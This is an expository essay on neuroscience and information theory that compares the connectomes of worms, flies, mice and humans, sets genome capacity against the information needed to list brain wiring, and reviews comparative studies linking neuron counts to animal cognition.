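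A release site in the fly usually faces several receiving cells. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports 46 million release sites and 312 million receiving sites detected in an earlier version of the male map. People had checked the neurons at both ends of 40.1% of the pairings, which gives about 125 million confirmed synapses.

No one has a connectome of a whole mouse brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) maps the largest piece, about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It holds more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, several times as many synapses as the fly's entire nervous system. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) covers the whole mouse brain, but it classifies cells by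 gene activity instead of mapping their connections. It lists 5,322 cell types, of which 5,205 are neurons. The human atlas from the same year, the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*, has 461 clusters of cells that divide into 3,313 subclusters.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Synapses | Types | Basis of the types | Neurons per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, all of it | 302 | 6,393 or 20,589 (chemical) | 118 | shape and wiring | 2.6 |
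| Fruit fly, female brain | 139,255 | about 50 million | 8,453 | shape and wiring | 16 |
| Fruit fly, male brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | about 125 million | 11,710 | shape and wiring | 14 |
| Mouse, whole brain | about 100 million | no count | 5,205 | gene activity | about 19,000 |
| Human, whole brain | about 86 billion | no count | 3,313 | gene activity | about 26 million |

(The human types include some cells that are not neurons, so the true number of neurons per type is a little higher.)

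The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its wide use suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces it to a study of four men's brains and calculates that such a small sample can only place the male average between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with the true value likely between 61 and 73 billion. The two ranges barely touch, and differences in sex, age or brain weight do not clearly explain why. Roberto Lent, who led the group with the lower count, still defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The dispute hardly matters for step 2, because the disputed range spans a factor of 1.6, while the human brain has hundreds of millions of times as many neurons as the worm.

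Human synapse totals are even less reliable, because they are calculated by multiplying other estimates. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse belongs to two cells. With 86 billion neurons, an average of 2,000 synapses per neuron gives a total of 86 trillion, and an average of 10,000 gives 430 trillion.

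### What counts as a type

The number of neuron types in the table rises 72-fold from worm to fly, then falls in the mouse and again in the human. But the types were defined in different ways, so the drop doesn't show that people have fewer kinds of neuron than flies. The worm and fly types are based on shape and wiring. For the mouse and human atlases, researchers measured which genes were active in each cell and used software to group similar cells.

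In the fly, sorting neurons by gene activity and by wiring can give very different results. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* (Styfhals, Zolotarov and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier gene-activity atlas of the fly brain in which a large group of neurons could not be sorted into distinct types, even though the atlas sampled more than 60% as many cells as the brain contains. Most of these neurons came from the central brain, where wiring distinguishes thousands of types with a few cells each. If gene activity fails to separate such small groups in the fly, it may also fail in the mouse. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) begins to link the mouse's gene-activity types to the shapes and electrical behaviour of its cells, but nobody can yet link them to wiring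 across a whole mammalian brain.

Each method also has settings that change the answer. Styfhals and colleagues first got 87 clusters from their octopus data and kept the 42 that reappeared when they repeated the analysis on random portions of it. Yao and colleagues group mouse brain cells at four levels, from 34 classes through 338 subclasses and 1,201 supertypes to the 5,322 types. When they tested how reliably cells could be reassigned to their original groups, the median accuracy was 98% for subclasses but 87% for types.

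Wiring types had a similar problem. Researchers had proposed types from an earlier map of part of one fly's brain, but about a third of these could not be found reliably in a second fly. Schlegel and colleagues therefore adopted a stricter definition, under which a type is a group of cells that are each more similar to cells in another brain than to any other cell in their own. This seems to have worked, since Berg and colleagues had to revise the typing of only about 4% of the female's neurons when they added the male.

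The human figure is the least certain because it comes from such a small share of the brain's cells. The mouse team examined about 5% of the cells in a mouse brain. The human team sampled just over three million cell nuclei from three donors. A human brain has about 170 billion cells, including the 84 billion non-neuronal cells reported in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, so the team sampled roughly one cell in 50,000 and could easily have missed rare types.

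Comparisons within one atlas avoid most of these difficulties, and they go against step 2. The human brain stem, which runs basic functions such as breathing, and the hypothalamus, which controls hunger and body temperature, both have many more types of neuron than the cortex, according to Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023). If more types of neuron made for more intelligence, the cortex should have the most. The mouse brain has the same pattern. Its upper part, including the cortex, contains relatively few types that differ sharply from one another, while its lower part contains many closely related types.

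### Repetition in the fly's eye and brain

The fly's optic lobe, the part of its brain behind each eye, is a large circuit that can be described briefly. The compound eye has about 800 facets. Light-sensitive cells behind them connect to about 800 cells of a type called L1, which connect to about 800 cells of a type called Mi1. Two rules, one for each step, cover all these connections. *Neuronal “parts list” and wiring diagram for a visual system* (Matsliah, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives all such rules for the roughly 38,500 neurons that lie wholly inside the right optic lobe, using only 226 cell types.

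A table with a row and a column for every neuron has 38,500 × 38,500 entries, or 1.48 billion. A table with a row and a column for every neuron type has 226 × 226 entries, or about 51,000, which makes it 29,000 times smaller.

Some of the information missing from the small table is easy to restore. The table shows that L1 cells connect to Mi1 cells but not which L1 cell connects to which Mi1 cell, and for these types a rule such as "connect to the partner behind the same facet" restores most of that. The builder must also know how many cells each type has, where they sit and how far they reach. Other omissions are harder to fix. A fifth of the synapses on these neurons are with cells that link the optic lobe to the rest of the brain, and including those cells raises the number of types above 700 and the table to about half a million entries. The small table also adds up the synapses of all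 the cells in a type, so it loses any differences between individual cells, whether from chance or from learning.

The fly's optic lobe repeats its cell types much more than the rest of the brain does, because an eye has to do the same job at hundreds of points. Even there, some types have a single cell, and the neurons that stay within one region of the lobe make up 17% of the cells but more than half of the types. The two optic lobes account for about 77,000 of the female's 139,255 neurons. The other neurons, about 62,000, fall into roughly 8,200 types, with fewer than eight cells per type on average, counting both sides of the brain. Much of the fly's central brain therefore consists of specialised parts, which gives step 2 a fair amount of support in insects.

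However, the comparison between the sexes suggests that a new behaviour does not have to involve many new parts. Male flies sing to females and fight in ways that females do not. Berg and colleagues found 262 types of neuron that only males have, about 2% of the male's total, and another 114 that differ in shape between the sexes. These few types also affect the wiring of other neurons. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, under 5% of the neurons in the male's brain are specific to males or differ in shape, but 12% are wired differently. The senses and the nerves that drive the muscles are largely the same in both sexes. Most of the differences are in the regions between them, where they send the same information to different circuits.

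### Layers, areas and a repeated circuit

The mammalian cortex is more like the fly's optic lobe than the fly's central brain. Nearly all of it has six layers. Signals from the senses arrive mainly in layer 4, through a relay called the thalamus. Cells in layers 2 and 3 mostly send their axons to other parts of the cortex. Layer 5 cells send theirs mainly to the brain stem, the spinal cord and other regions below the cortex, and layer 6 cells mainly back to the thalamus. The frontal cortex varies this plan. Its rear part, which controls movement, has hardly any layer 4, but in primates much of the prefrontal cortex in front of it has a distinct one.

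Anatomists also divide the sheet into areas according to the thickness and cell density of the layers. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map has about fifty areas, about a dozen of them frontal. A 2016 map by Matthew Glasser and colleagues, which combines anatomy with brain scans, has 180 in each half of the human brain.

In 1957 Vernon Mountcastle reported evidence that these areas might be variations on one design. When he pushed an electrode straight down through the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch, the neurons along its path responded to the same kind of stimulus at the same place on the body. When he pushed it in at a slant, the preferred stimulus changed abruptly every fraction of a millimetre. Mountcastle inferred that the cortex is made of narrow vertical columns, and by 1978 he was arguing that all of them carry out much the same operation. On this view, an area handles vision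 or planning because of what it connects to, and a bigger cortex needs more columns but no new kind of circuit.

Soon afterwards, A. J. Rockel and colleagues counted the neurons in strips of cortex of a fixed width, and their results seemed to confirm the idea. They found about 110 neurons from top to bottom in almost every area they examined, in animals from mouse to human. The main exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, which had more than twice as many.

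Later counts showed that the cortex is not strictly uniform. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes how neuron density varies between species, areas and layers. Density generally falls as brains get larger, though less steeply in primates than in other placental mammals. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortical surface differs about threefold among primate species.

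These counts are consistent with a weaker version of the claim, that the areas are adjustments of a common circuit, and the description would still be short. If each of the 180 human areas needed a hundred settings, such as the thickness of a layer or the density of a cell type, and each setting took 10 bits, the adjustments would take 180,000 bits, or about 22 kilobytes. The hundred settings are a guess, but even ten thousand per area would take only about 2 megabytes, for a cortex with about 16 billion neurons. The estimate would fail if areas differed in ways that no short list of settings captures, and a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex is too small a sample to rule that out.

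### Is the human frontal cortex special?

The human cortex as a whole is about what we would expect in a large primate. It holds 19% of the brain's neurons, within the range of 12 to 25% found in most mammals. It has 12 to 16 billion neurons, which fits the trend among primates but is more than the 6 to 11 billion in the cortex of whales and elephants, whose brains are larger.

Anatomists disagree about whether the frontal cortex is disproportionately large in humans, but three studies suggest it isn't. Using brain scans, Katerina Semendeferi and colleagues found in 2002 that it makes up about 38% of the cortex in humans, compared with roughly 35 to 38% in the great apes. In 2013, Robert Barton and Chris Venditti reanalysed several sets of measurements and concluded that human frontal lobes are no larger than the size of the rest of the brain predicts. In 2016, Mariana Gabi and colleagues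 counted cells and found that the prefrontal region contains about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates.

By contrast, Chad Donahue and colleagues reported in 2018 that prefrontal grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, makes up a share of the cortex 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees and 1.9 times as large as in macaques. For the white matter underneath, which consists of long axons, the ratios were 1.7 and 2.4.

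Much of the disagreement comes from where researchers draw the boundary of the prefrontal cortex. The frontal lobe also includes areas that control movement, so measuring the whole lobe can hide prefrontal growth. Gabi and colleagues treated everything in front of a landmark in the middle of the brain as prefrontal, which leaves out some prefrontal tissue. Donahue and colleagues traced the areas themselves, but measured volume and did not count neurons. Their results make it plausible that the human prefrontal cortex gained space and especially wiring. But the difference from a chimpanzee is less than twofold, which is small compared with the contrast that step 2 starts from. A larger share of the same tissue also adds parts, but no new kinds of parts.

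Individual neurons differ more. Most excitatory synapses on a cortical neuron sit on spines, which are tiny bumps on its dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Guy Elston and colleagues found that pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the cortex, have on average 72% more spines in the human prefrontal cortex than in the macaque's, and nearly four times as many as in the marmoset's. Within a macaque's brain, a prefrontal pyramidal cell can have more than ten times as many spines as one in the primary visual cortex. With more spines, a cell can combine more signals and has more synapses that learning can change. A longer period of growth might produce the extra spines from the same developmental plan.

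Gene activity gives the closest comparison of cell types across species. In 2022, Shaojie Ma and colleagues compared more than 600,000 cell nuclei from one part of the prefrontal cortex in humans, chimpanzees, macaques and marmosets. Most cell types were present in all four species, but a few were found in only some of them, and many shared types used certain genes differently. For example, some human neurons make an enzyme needed to produce dopamine, while their counterparts in the other species make a different signalling substance. Such changes may greatly affect how the circuit behaves, but most are changes to existing parts. *Why a Bigger Brain?*, a textbook chapter on brain design, notes that every part anatomists have identified in a mouse's brain also exists in a macaque's and a human's, although the human cortex has about a thousand times as many neurons as the mouse's.

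### The cost of longer wires

The wiring between distant regions does grow faster than the brain's grey matter. A cow's brain has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse's. If each neuron connected to the same fraction of the others in both animals, the cow would need 10,000 times as many connections, and most of them would have to be longer. No brain scales this way, but Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 species of mammal in 2000 and found that white matter volume grows as roughly the 1.23 power of grey matter volume. Ten times as much grey matter comes with about seventeen times as much white matter.

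Longer axons also delay signals, and speeding those signals up takes a lot of energy and space. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its pulses only about 40% faster. By this rule, a signal that has to cover twice the distance in the same time needs an axon four times as wide. That axon has 16 times the cross-section and twice the length, so it takes up 32 times the space. Myelin, a fatty insulation around many long axons, considerably improves this trade-off. *Why a Bigger Brain?* puts the increase in energy use higher, because the density of mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, is about the same in thick and thin axons. Doubling the width then quadruples both the energy use and the space.

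Thinner axons would save both, but there is a physical limit to how thin they can be. The channels that produce an electrical pulse sometimes open by accident, and an axon less than about 150 to 200 nanometres wide has so few of them that one accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

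Brains deal with these problems by keeping most connections local. As brains get larger, the cortex divides into more areas, with dense wiring inside each and relatively few long connections between them, and its left and right halves specialise. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks this division is largely a way of coping with the wiring problem and "doesn't tell us that the brain is smarter", though anatomists long regarded it as a mark of intelligence. If he is right, a large brain can have a more complicated layout than a small one simply because it is large, and part of the contrast behind step 2 has little to do with capability.

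The brain mass needed to add neurons also varies among mammals. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains do, so doubling a rodent's brain mass adds only 60% more neurons. Jon Kaas and colleagues found that most cortical neurons in primates hardly enlarge. An owl monkey has twice the brain mass of a marmoset and roughly twice as many neurons. At the rodent rate, a brain with 100 billion neurons, the rounded figure for humans at the time, would weigh 45 kilograms instead of 1.4. A change in how neurons grow thus let primates add neurons with much less extra mass than had seemed to be generally required.

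### Which kind of complexity grows, and by how much

The number of neurons grows most, increasing by a factor of about 285 million from the roundworm to the whole human brain. If the prefrontal cortex has 8% of the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex, it has about 1.3 billion, or four million times as many as the worm.

The number of neuron types appears to grow far less than the number of neurons. The human atlas has 28 times as many types as the worm has classes. The atlas defines types by gene activity, so wiring might divide them further, but even if each type split into a hundred, the increase would be about 2,800-fold. The worm and the fly make a fairer comparison because researchers classified their neurons by similar methods. The fly has 461 times as many neurons as the worm and 72 times as many types, so the number of types grew as about the 0.7 power of the number of neurons.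 At that rate, humans would have about 90 million types. The human atlas has far fewer, and the repetition in the cortex makes so many types unlikely, though only a wiring map of a mammal's brain could rule them out.

The capacity for learned content rises with the number of synapses, which ranges from thousands in the roundworm to perhaps hundreds of trillions in a person. On the most conservative figures, that is a four-billion-fold increase. This increase is in room for learning, since a synapse that can change may not have stored anything.

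Anatomy gives only upper limits on description length. A connectome can be written as a list of the neurons that each neuron connects to. Naming one of the 279 worm neurons in the main reconstruction takes about 8 bits, and the worm has 2,708 distinct connections between them, so its list takes about 22,000 bits. The fly's 15.1 million connections take about 17 bits each, or 260 million bits, nearly 12,000 times as many as the worm's. A similar list for a human brain would take thousands of trillions of bits. But the optic lobe shows that such lists can be far longer than a plan that would produce much the same circuit, and an adult's wiring also includes learned content.

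## How much genetic information specifies a brain

An animal's genome, its complete set of DNA, limits how much information about brain wiring it can inherit, however much of the adult's wiring comes from learning. DNA is a chain of chemical units, or letters, of four kinds. Each letter carries at most 2 bits, so a genome of *n* letters can distinguish at most 4ⁿ designs, and any difference in brain architecture that two animals owe to their DNA has to fit into 2*n* bits. This limit overestimates the information available for the brain, because the same letters also have to specify the gut, the skin and the rest of the body.

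### The sums for a worm and a person

The human genome is about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the two species have similar numbers of genes, the stretches of DNA from which cells make proteins. Kovács, Barabási and Barabási (2020) use a round figure of 20,000 for both in *Uncovering the genetic blueprint of the C. elegans nervous system*. A similar number of genes could distinguish many more neurons because genes can label neurons in combination. Nine genes that are each on or off give 512 combinations, enough for every neuron in the worm to have a different one. Thirty-seven genes give 137 billion, enough for every neuron in a human brain. *Molecular topography of an entire nervous system* shows that combinations of active genes do identify the worm's neuron classes.

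| | Roundworm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in the genome | 100 million | 3 billion |
| Most the genome can hold | 200 million bits | 6 billion bits |
| Synapses | 7,000 to 8,000 | 100 trillion |
| Bits to name the receiving neuron | about 8 | 33 |
| Bits to list the wiring | about 60,000 | 3.3 quadrillion |
| List compared with genome | 0.03% of it | 550,000 times as long |

The total for the human brain comes from *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe, 2022), which allows 33 bits to pick one neuron out of 10 billion. The paper calls the total a petabyte, but 3.3 quadrillion bits is about 0.41 petabytes. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) assumes 100 billion neurons, which requires 37 bits per synapse, and concludes that the genome is at least a million times too small to specify every connection.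 Zador's own figures give a factor of about 620,000. With 86 billion neurons and the published range of synapse estimates, the factor is between roughly half a million and 2.6 million.

A list of the brain's synapses could be shortened because most connections are local, and choosing among the nearest 100,000 neurons takes 17 bits instead of 33. But even at one bit per synapse, the list would be about 17,000 times as long as the genome.

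The calculation for the worm also leaves plenty of room for error. *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network reveals positive feedforward* (2026) uses the larger reconstruction, with 20,589 chemical synapses, and listing even these takes only about 170,000 bits, less than 0.1% of what the worm's genome can hold. The worm's genome could therefore specify its wiring connection by connection, but the human genome could not do the same for a person's brain.

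The inherited design could have grown more than 30-fold from worm to human. The worm's wiring needs no more than about 60,000 bits, and the human genome has room for 6 billion, so the human wiring plan could be up to 100,000 times as long. That is still far less than the growth in synapses, which is at least four-billion-fold. Genome length is also a poor guide to complexity, since the marbled lungfish, as Zador points out, has more than 40 times as much DNA as a person.

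### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and wiring the "genomic bottleneck". It matters because many animals are competent almost from birth. A colt walks within hours, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. The circuits for such behaviour must depend heavily on the genome, yet a mammal's genome cannot list their connections one by one. Zador concludes that it holds rules for wiring instead. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size.

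Zador thinks the genome's limited capacity may even help, because a wiring rule short enough to fit in the genome has to be fairly general, like one that repeats the same circuit across the cortex.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network can pass through such a bottleneck and still work. They trained two artificial networks together. The larger one does a task, such as reading handwritten digits. The smaller one, the "genome" network, takes the labels of two units in the larger network and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the larger network's weights.

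In each round of training, the task network learns for a while, the genome network learns to approximate the new weights, and the task network starts the next round from that approximation. For the digits, Shuvaev and colleagues ran 500 rounds, then measured how well the task network performed with the generated weights and no further training.

| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct when trained without compression |
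|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. At 322-fold compression, 1,973 numbers replace 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, the score on digits fell to chance, so the genome network had captured the weights' arrangement and not just their typical sizes. In the video game BeamRider, the generated network played almost as well as a trained one at about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated cheetah learning to run, the network started close to its final performance at 4.9-fold compression and got only modestly worse with more compression.

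The method has limits. The generated networks started ahead, but on the photographs they learned no faster than other networks. A genome network trained on digits did not help with pictures of clothing, and the network it generated learned them slightly more slowly than one with random weights. The procedure also steers training towards networks that compress well, so the results show that such networks exist for these tasks but not that every skill has one.

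The compression is also far below the half-million-fold that a human brain would need. However, Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so much larger networks could allow much higher ratios. Finding the short description required repeated training on the task itself, so these results are evidence about how short a description can be, but hardly about how hard it is to design.

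Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty of the task in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They trained networks to determine whether the last *N* digits of a string of 0s and 1s contain an odd or even number of 1s. The network grows by one copy of a module each time *N* increases by one. Training the links between modules directly adds *M*² weights per step, where *M* is the number of units in a module, so 80 units means 6,400 new weights. When a small generator network produces the links instead, its size stays nearly constant as *N* rises, and networks built this way still handled *N* = 40.

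By this measure, capability rose many times over with almost no addition to the plan for the connections. But the task suits the method unusually well, since each step repeats the last with one more digit to remember. A mind that had to master many unrelated skills might need to add more to the plan.

### Wiring rules in the worm

These generator networks are inventions, and biologists would like to know the rules that animals use. Kovács and colleagues looked for them in the worm's gap junctions. Each of the two cells supplies half of the channel, which it builds from proteins called innexins, so a rule might be that cells with innexin A can join cells with innexin B. The model is a single equation:

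*B* = *XOX*ᵀ

*X* records which innexin genes are active in each neuron, *O* gives the rules for which innexins can join, and *B* records which pairs of neurons have gap junctions (*X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns swapped). Biologists have measured *X* and *B*, though with many errors, so Kovács and colleagues solved for *O*, favouring solutions with few strong rules. They counted only pairs of neurons that touch, because a missing gap junction between distant cells isn't evidence against a rule. Among 185 neurons at the front of the worm, 5,592 pairs touch and 601 of those have gap junctions. The fit produced 19 rules, five of which already had experimental support.

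*Deciphering the genetic code of neuronal type connectivity through bilinear modeling* (Qiao and Nelson, 2024) tests how much of the wiring such rules explain. The score is the chance that a model ranks a pair of neurons with a gap junction above a pair without one, so guessing scores 0.5. Kovács and colleagues' rules and Qiao and Nelson's own model both scored 0.64, so innexins alone are far from enough to explain the wiring. Qiao and Nelson's approach did much better in the mouse retina, where it used many more genes and predicted connections between types of cell instead of individual cells. The reconstructed wiring had a correlation of 0.83 with the real wiring and missed 9 of 115 connections.

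Some of the missing information in the worm is probably about position. *Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species reveals patterns of nervous* (2025) uses how close neurons are to each other to predict accurately which ones form synapses in two distantly related roundworm species. But contact isn't sufficient, since a typical neuron in a young worm sends synapses to only 12% of the neurons it touches, according to *A gene expression atlas of a juvenile nervous system* (2025).

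The atlas also compares the genes active in a neuron's synaptic targets with those active in neighbours it touches but sends no synapses to. In 70 of 75 clear differences, the gene was more active in the non-target neighbours. Many of the worm's wiring rules may therefore work by preventing connections. However, each neuron has more of these neighbours than targets, which makes higher gene activity in the neighbours easier to detect.

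In an animal this small, specifying connections by rules saves little information over listing them. It takes 3,330 bits to record which of the 18 innexins with published data each of the 185 neurons makes, and about 4,500 bits to list a partner for each of the 601 junctions. The saving becomes large when thousands or millions of cells share a label, as they do in a mammal. Shared labels should produce groups of neurons that all connect to the same second group. *A Genetic Model of the Connectome* (Barabási and Barabási, 2020) reports large groups of this kind in the connectomes of three species, more often than chance would produce.

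### Kurzweil's argument and the developmental objection

In 2011, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used genome size to answer an essay on the complexity brake by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves. Allen and Greaves had written that evolution and the environment refined every circuit in the brain individually. Kurzweil replied that this was impossible, because such a design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, and he put the whole genome at about 800 million. He estimated that the genome compresses to 50 million bytes, with roughly half of those for the brain. He argued that the rest of the brain's apparent complexity comes from repetition, as in the cerebellum, where one basic wiring pattern recurs billions of times.

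Kurzweil's compressed figure depends on how much repeated DNA one treats as redundant, but even the uncompressed genome is far too small to hold a separate design for every connection. This limit does not settle how many larger circuits have their own designs. Even 25 million bytes is 200 million bits, enough for 100,000 circuits at 2,000 bits each. If "circuit" means something the size of a brain region or a small nucleus, Allen and Greaves could be largely right. The size of the genome also does not measure how much search it took to find its contents. Zador describes evolution as having tested countless quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years.

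The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked an earlier version of Kurzweil's argument in 2010, objecting that the genome is not a program for a brain. A brain comes from proteins acting on each other inside cells, and from cells acting on each other as they divide, move and respond to their surroundings. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* makes the related point that genomic "encoding" is a metaphor. A gene leads to a particular protein only under normal conditions, and factors outside the genome can redirect development without changing the DNA.

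The objection is correct. DNA is useless without an egg cell and a suitable place to grow, so in terms of description length, the genome is a program without its interpreter. A complete description of how to build a brain would have to include the egg cell and its environment.

*Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (Fehrman, Morra and Naumann, 2026) shows how much a short program can rely on information from outside it. The researchers evolved compact programs that wire the controller of a simulated animal at any age. Programs optimized at only three ages usually also worked at the ages between, while programs optimized at one age generally failed at others. But the researchers specified when each neuron appears, where it sits and how quickly it responds, and this information doesn't count towards the program's length.

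Kurzweil's conclusion about individual synapses holds despite this objection. To specify every human synapse, the egg and its surroundings would have to supply about half a million times as much design information as the genome. If they supplied as much as the genome does, the gap would shrink only from 550,000-fold to 275,000-fold. Worms and people also share much of the interpreter, since both build proteins and divide cells in much the same way, and the shared part adds nothing to the difference between them. The objection does more to weaken estimates of how much code a programmer would need to write, because a computer lacks the cellular machinery that interprets the genome.

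Experience doesn't close the gap either, on the figures von der Malsburg and colleagues use. They cite an estimate that people store only 1 or 2 bits a second in permanent memory, or a few billion bits in a lifetime. That estimate may miss much of what people learn without being able to recall it, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about a million for experience to account for the whole list.

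Von der Malsburg and colleagues think self-organization makes up the difference. In vertebrates, for example, nerve fibres from the eye reach their target in the brain in more or less random order. Signals passing along them then strengthen some connections and weaken others until the fibres form an orderly map of the retina.

Some of the connections on the list may also result from chance rather than design, as they would under a rule that Shuvaev and colleagues mention: "let each neuron connect on average to 10% of nearby neighbors".

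### From chimpanzee to human

The small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees seems to show that the step to human intelligence needed little new design. In 2005, the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium published the first draft of the chimpanzee genome. It counted about 35 million single-letter differences between the two species, just over 1% of the letters, and about five million places where one genome has gained or lost a stretch of DNA.

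The 35 million letters that differ between the human and chimpanzee genomes are only one per cent of the genome, but an efficient list of where they are and how they differ takes about 330 million bits. Roughly half of the changes happened on the chimpanzee's side after the two lineages split, which leaves about 180 million bits for the human side. That is nearly as much as the worm's entire genome can hold, even without counting stretches of DNA that were gained or lost, so it is only a loose upper limit on the added design.

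The true addition is probably much shorter, because most of these changes have little or no effect, and many of the rest affect parts of the body other than the brain, such as the immune system or the skin. But we can't work out how much shorter by counting letters. One changed letter in a stretch of DNA that controls growth may matter more than a million elsewhere, and a few human genes can enlarge an animal's cortex when inserted.

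The comparison does show that evolution produced the human brain by editing an existing genetic plan. The single-letter edits amount to about 3% of the human genome's information capacity, so the plan for the brain can't have grown much unless the stretches of DNA gained and lost, or the brain's share of the edits, are unusually large. Human abilities in language, reasoning and technology grew by far more than a few per cent on almost any test, which counts against description length rising in proportion to capability, at least over this most recent period of evolution.

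Zador goes further and suggests that language and reason may be fairly easy to achieve once the neural foundation exists. Zador's evidence is that modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and that the human brain seems to use no principle that a mouse's lacks. If Zador is right, most of the difficulty lay in the foundation. The basic organization of the mammalian cortex was in place about 100 million years ago, some 400 million years after the first vertebrates.

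## What goes with capability when species and people are compared

Humans and chimpanzees are only one pair of close relatives, and step 2 needs scores from many more species. Biologists get these scores either by giving different species the same problem or by collecting reports of what wild animals do unprompted.

### Self-control and innovation

In one of the largest experiments of this sort, Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave 567 animals from 36 species two problems meant to measure self-control, both described in *The comparative science of “self-control”*. In the A-not-B task, an animal finds food several times in the same place, then watches the experimenter move it somewhere else. It fails if it still searches the old place. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the side of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal fails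 if it reaches straight for the visible food and hits the wall.

Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best, considerably better than brain volume corrected for body mass. But *The comparative science of "self-control"* denies that this shows how self-control evolved. Researchers usually reserve the term for turning down a small reward now to get a larger one later. The cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back a useless movement. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) places this at the undemanding end of the scale.

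Such tests can also favour one species' senses or motives over another's. An animal that finds food by smell may go to the open end of the cylinder without having to restrain itself, while one that has never met a transparent barrier may fail out of inexperience. A very hungry animal may lunge where a well-fed one would take its time. Parrots will wait unusually long for a larger reward, yet they did much worse than crows on the cylinder test. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* leaves open whether the birds or the task explains the poor result.

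The link with brain size may not hold for mammals in general either. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reports that only anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes) scored reliably above chance on the three-cup A-not-B task. Brain size correlated with scores among anthropoids but not among other mammals. Some of the groups are tiny, though. The average for birds rests on three data points, so their failure to beat chance is weak evidence about birds.

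Field reports provide evidence of innovation without artificial tasks. Ornithologists publish short notes when they see a bird eat something new or get food in a new way, and biologists have gathered more than 4,400 of these. The raw counts are misleading because people notice more new behaviour in birds that are widespread, live near towns or attract a lot of research. Biologists corrected for this and compared 99 species whose neurons they had counted. Birds with more neurons in the pallium, which corresponds to the mammalian cortex but lacks its layers, innovated more. The pattern remained when the biologists allowed for body mass, and the number of neurons in the brain stem predicted innovation less well.

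Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues consider this the only study so far to combine measured neuron numbers with statistics that allow for shared ancestry (*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, 2025). Without such statistics, a dozen crow species that inherited large brains and inventive habits from one ancestor would count as a dozen independent cases of the two occurring together.

Results based on brain size are less consistent. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* reports that innovation in birds goes with brain size corrected for body size but not with absolute size, the reverse of what MacLean and colleagues found for self-control. Ostriches, emus and turkeys make absolute size a poor measure, since they have fairly large brains in very large bodies and a reputation for poor cognitive skills. That reputation may be partly unfair,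 because in *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem*, birds from the group that includes ostriches and emus worked out a new way to get food. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found a correlation of −0.046, practically zero, between innovation rate and brain size across 144 species living outside their native range.

### The case for counting neurons

Brain volume is a crude measure because neurons vary so much in size. Herculano-Houzel, in *Embodied (Embrained?) Cognitive Evolution, at Last!*, argues that biologists should count neurons instead, and that the number of neurons in the cortex best predicts how species differ in cognitive performance. She also rejects the usual correction for body mass, which she thinks overrates small animals and adds noise.

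Crows provide the most striking evidence for this view. Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws did as well as great apes on the cylinder task. Brain size predicted scores among the birds, as Chappell (2016) points out in *Bird brains*, but it could not explain why they matched primates with much larger brains. The number of neurons might explain it, since according to Herculano-Houzel, crows and large parrots have as many neurons in the pallium as macaques have in the cortex. People also have more cortical neurons than whales and elephants, whose brains are larger.

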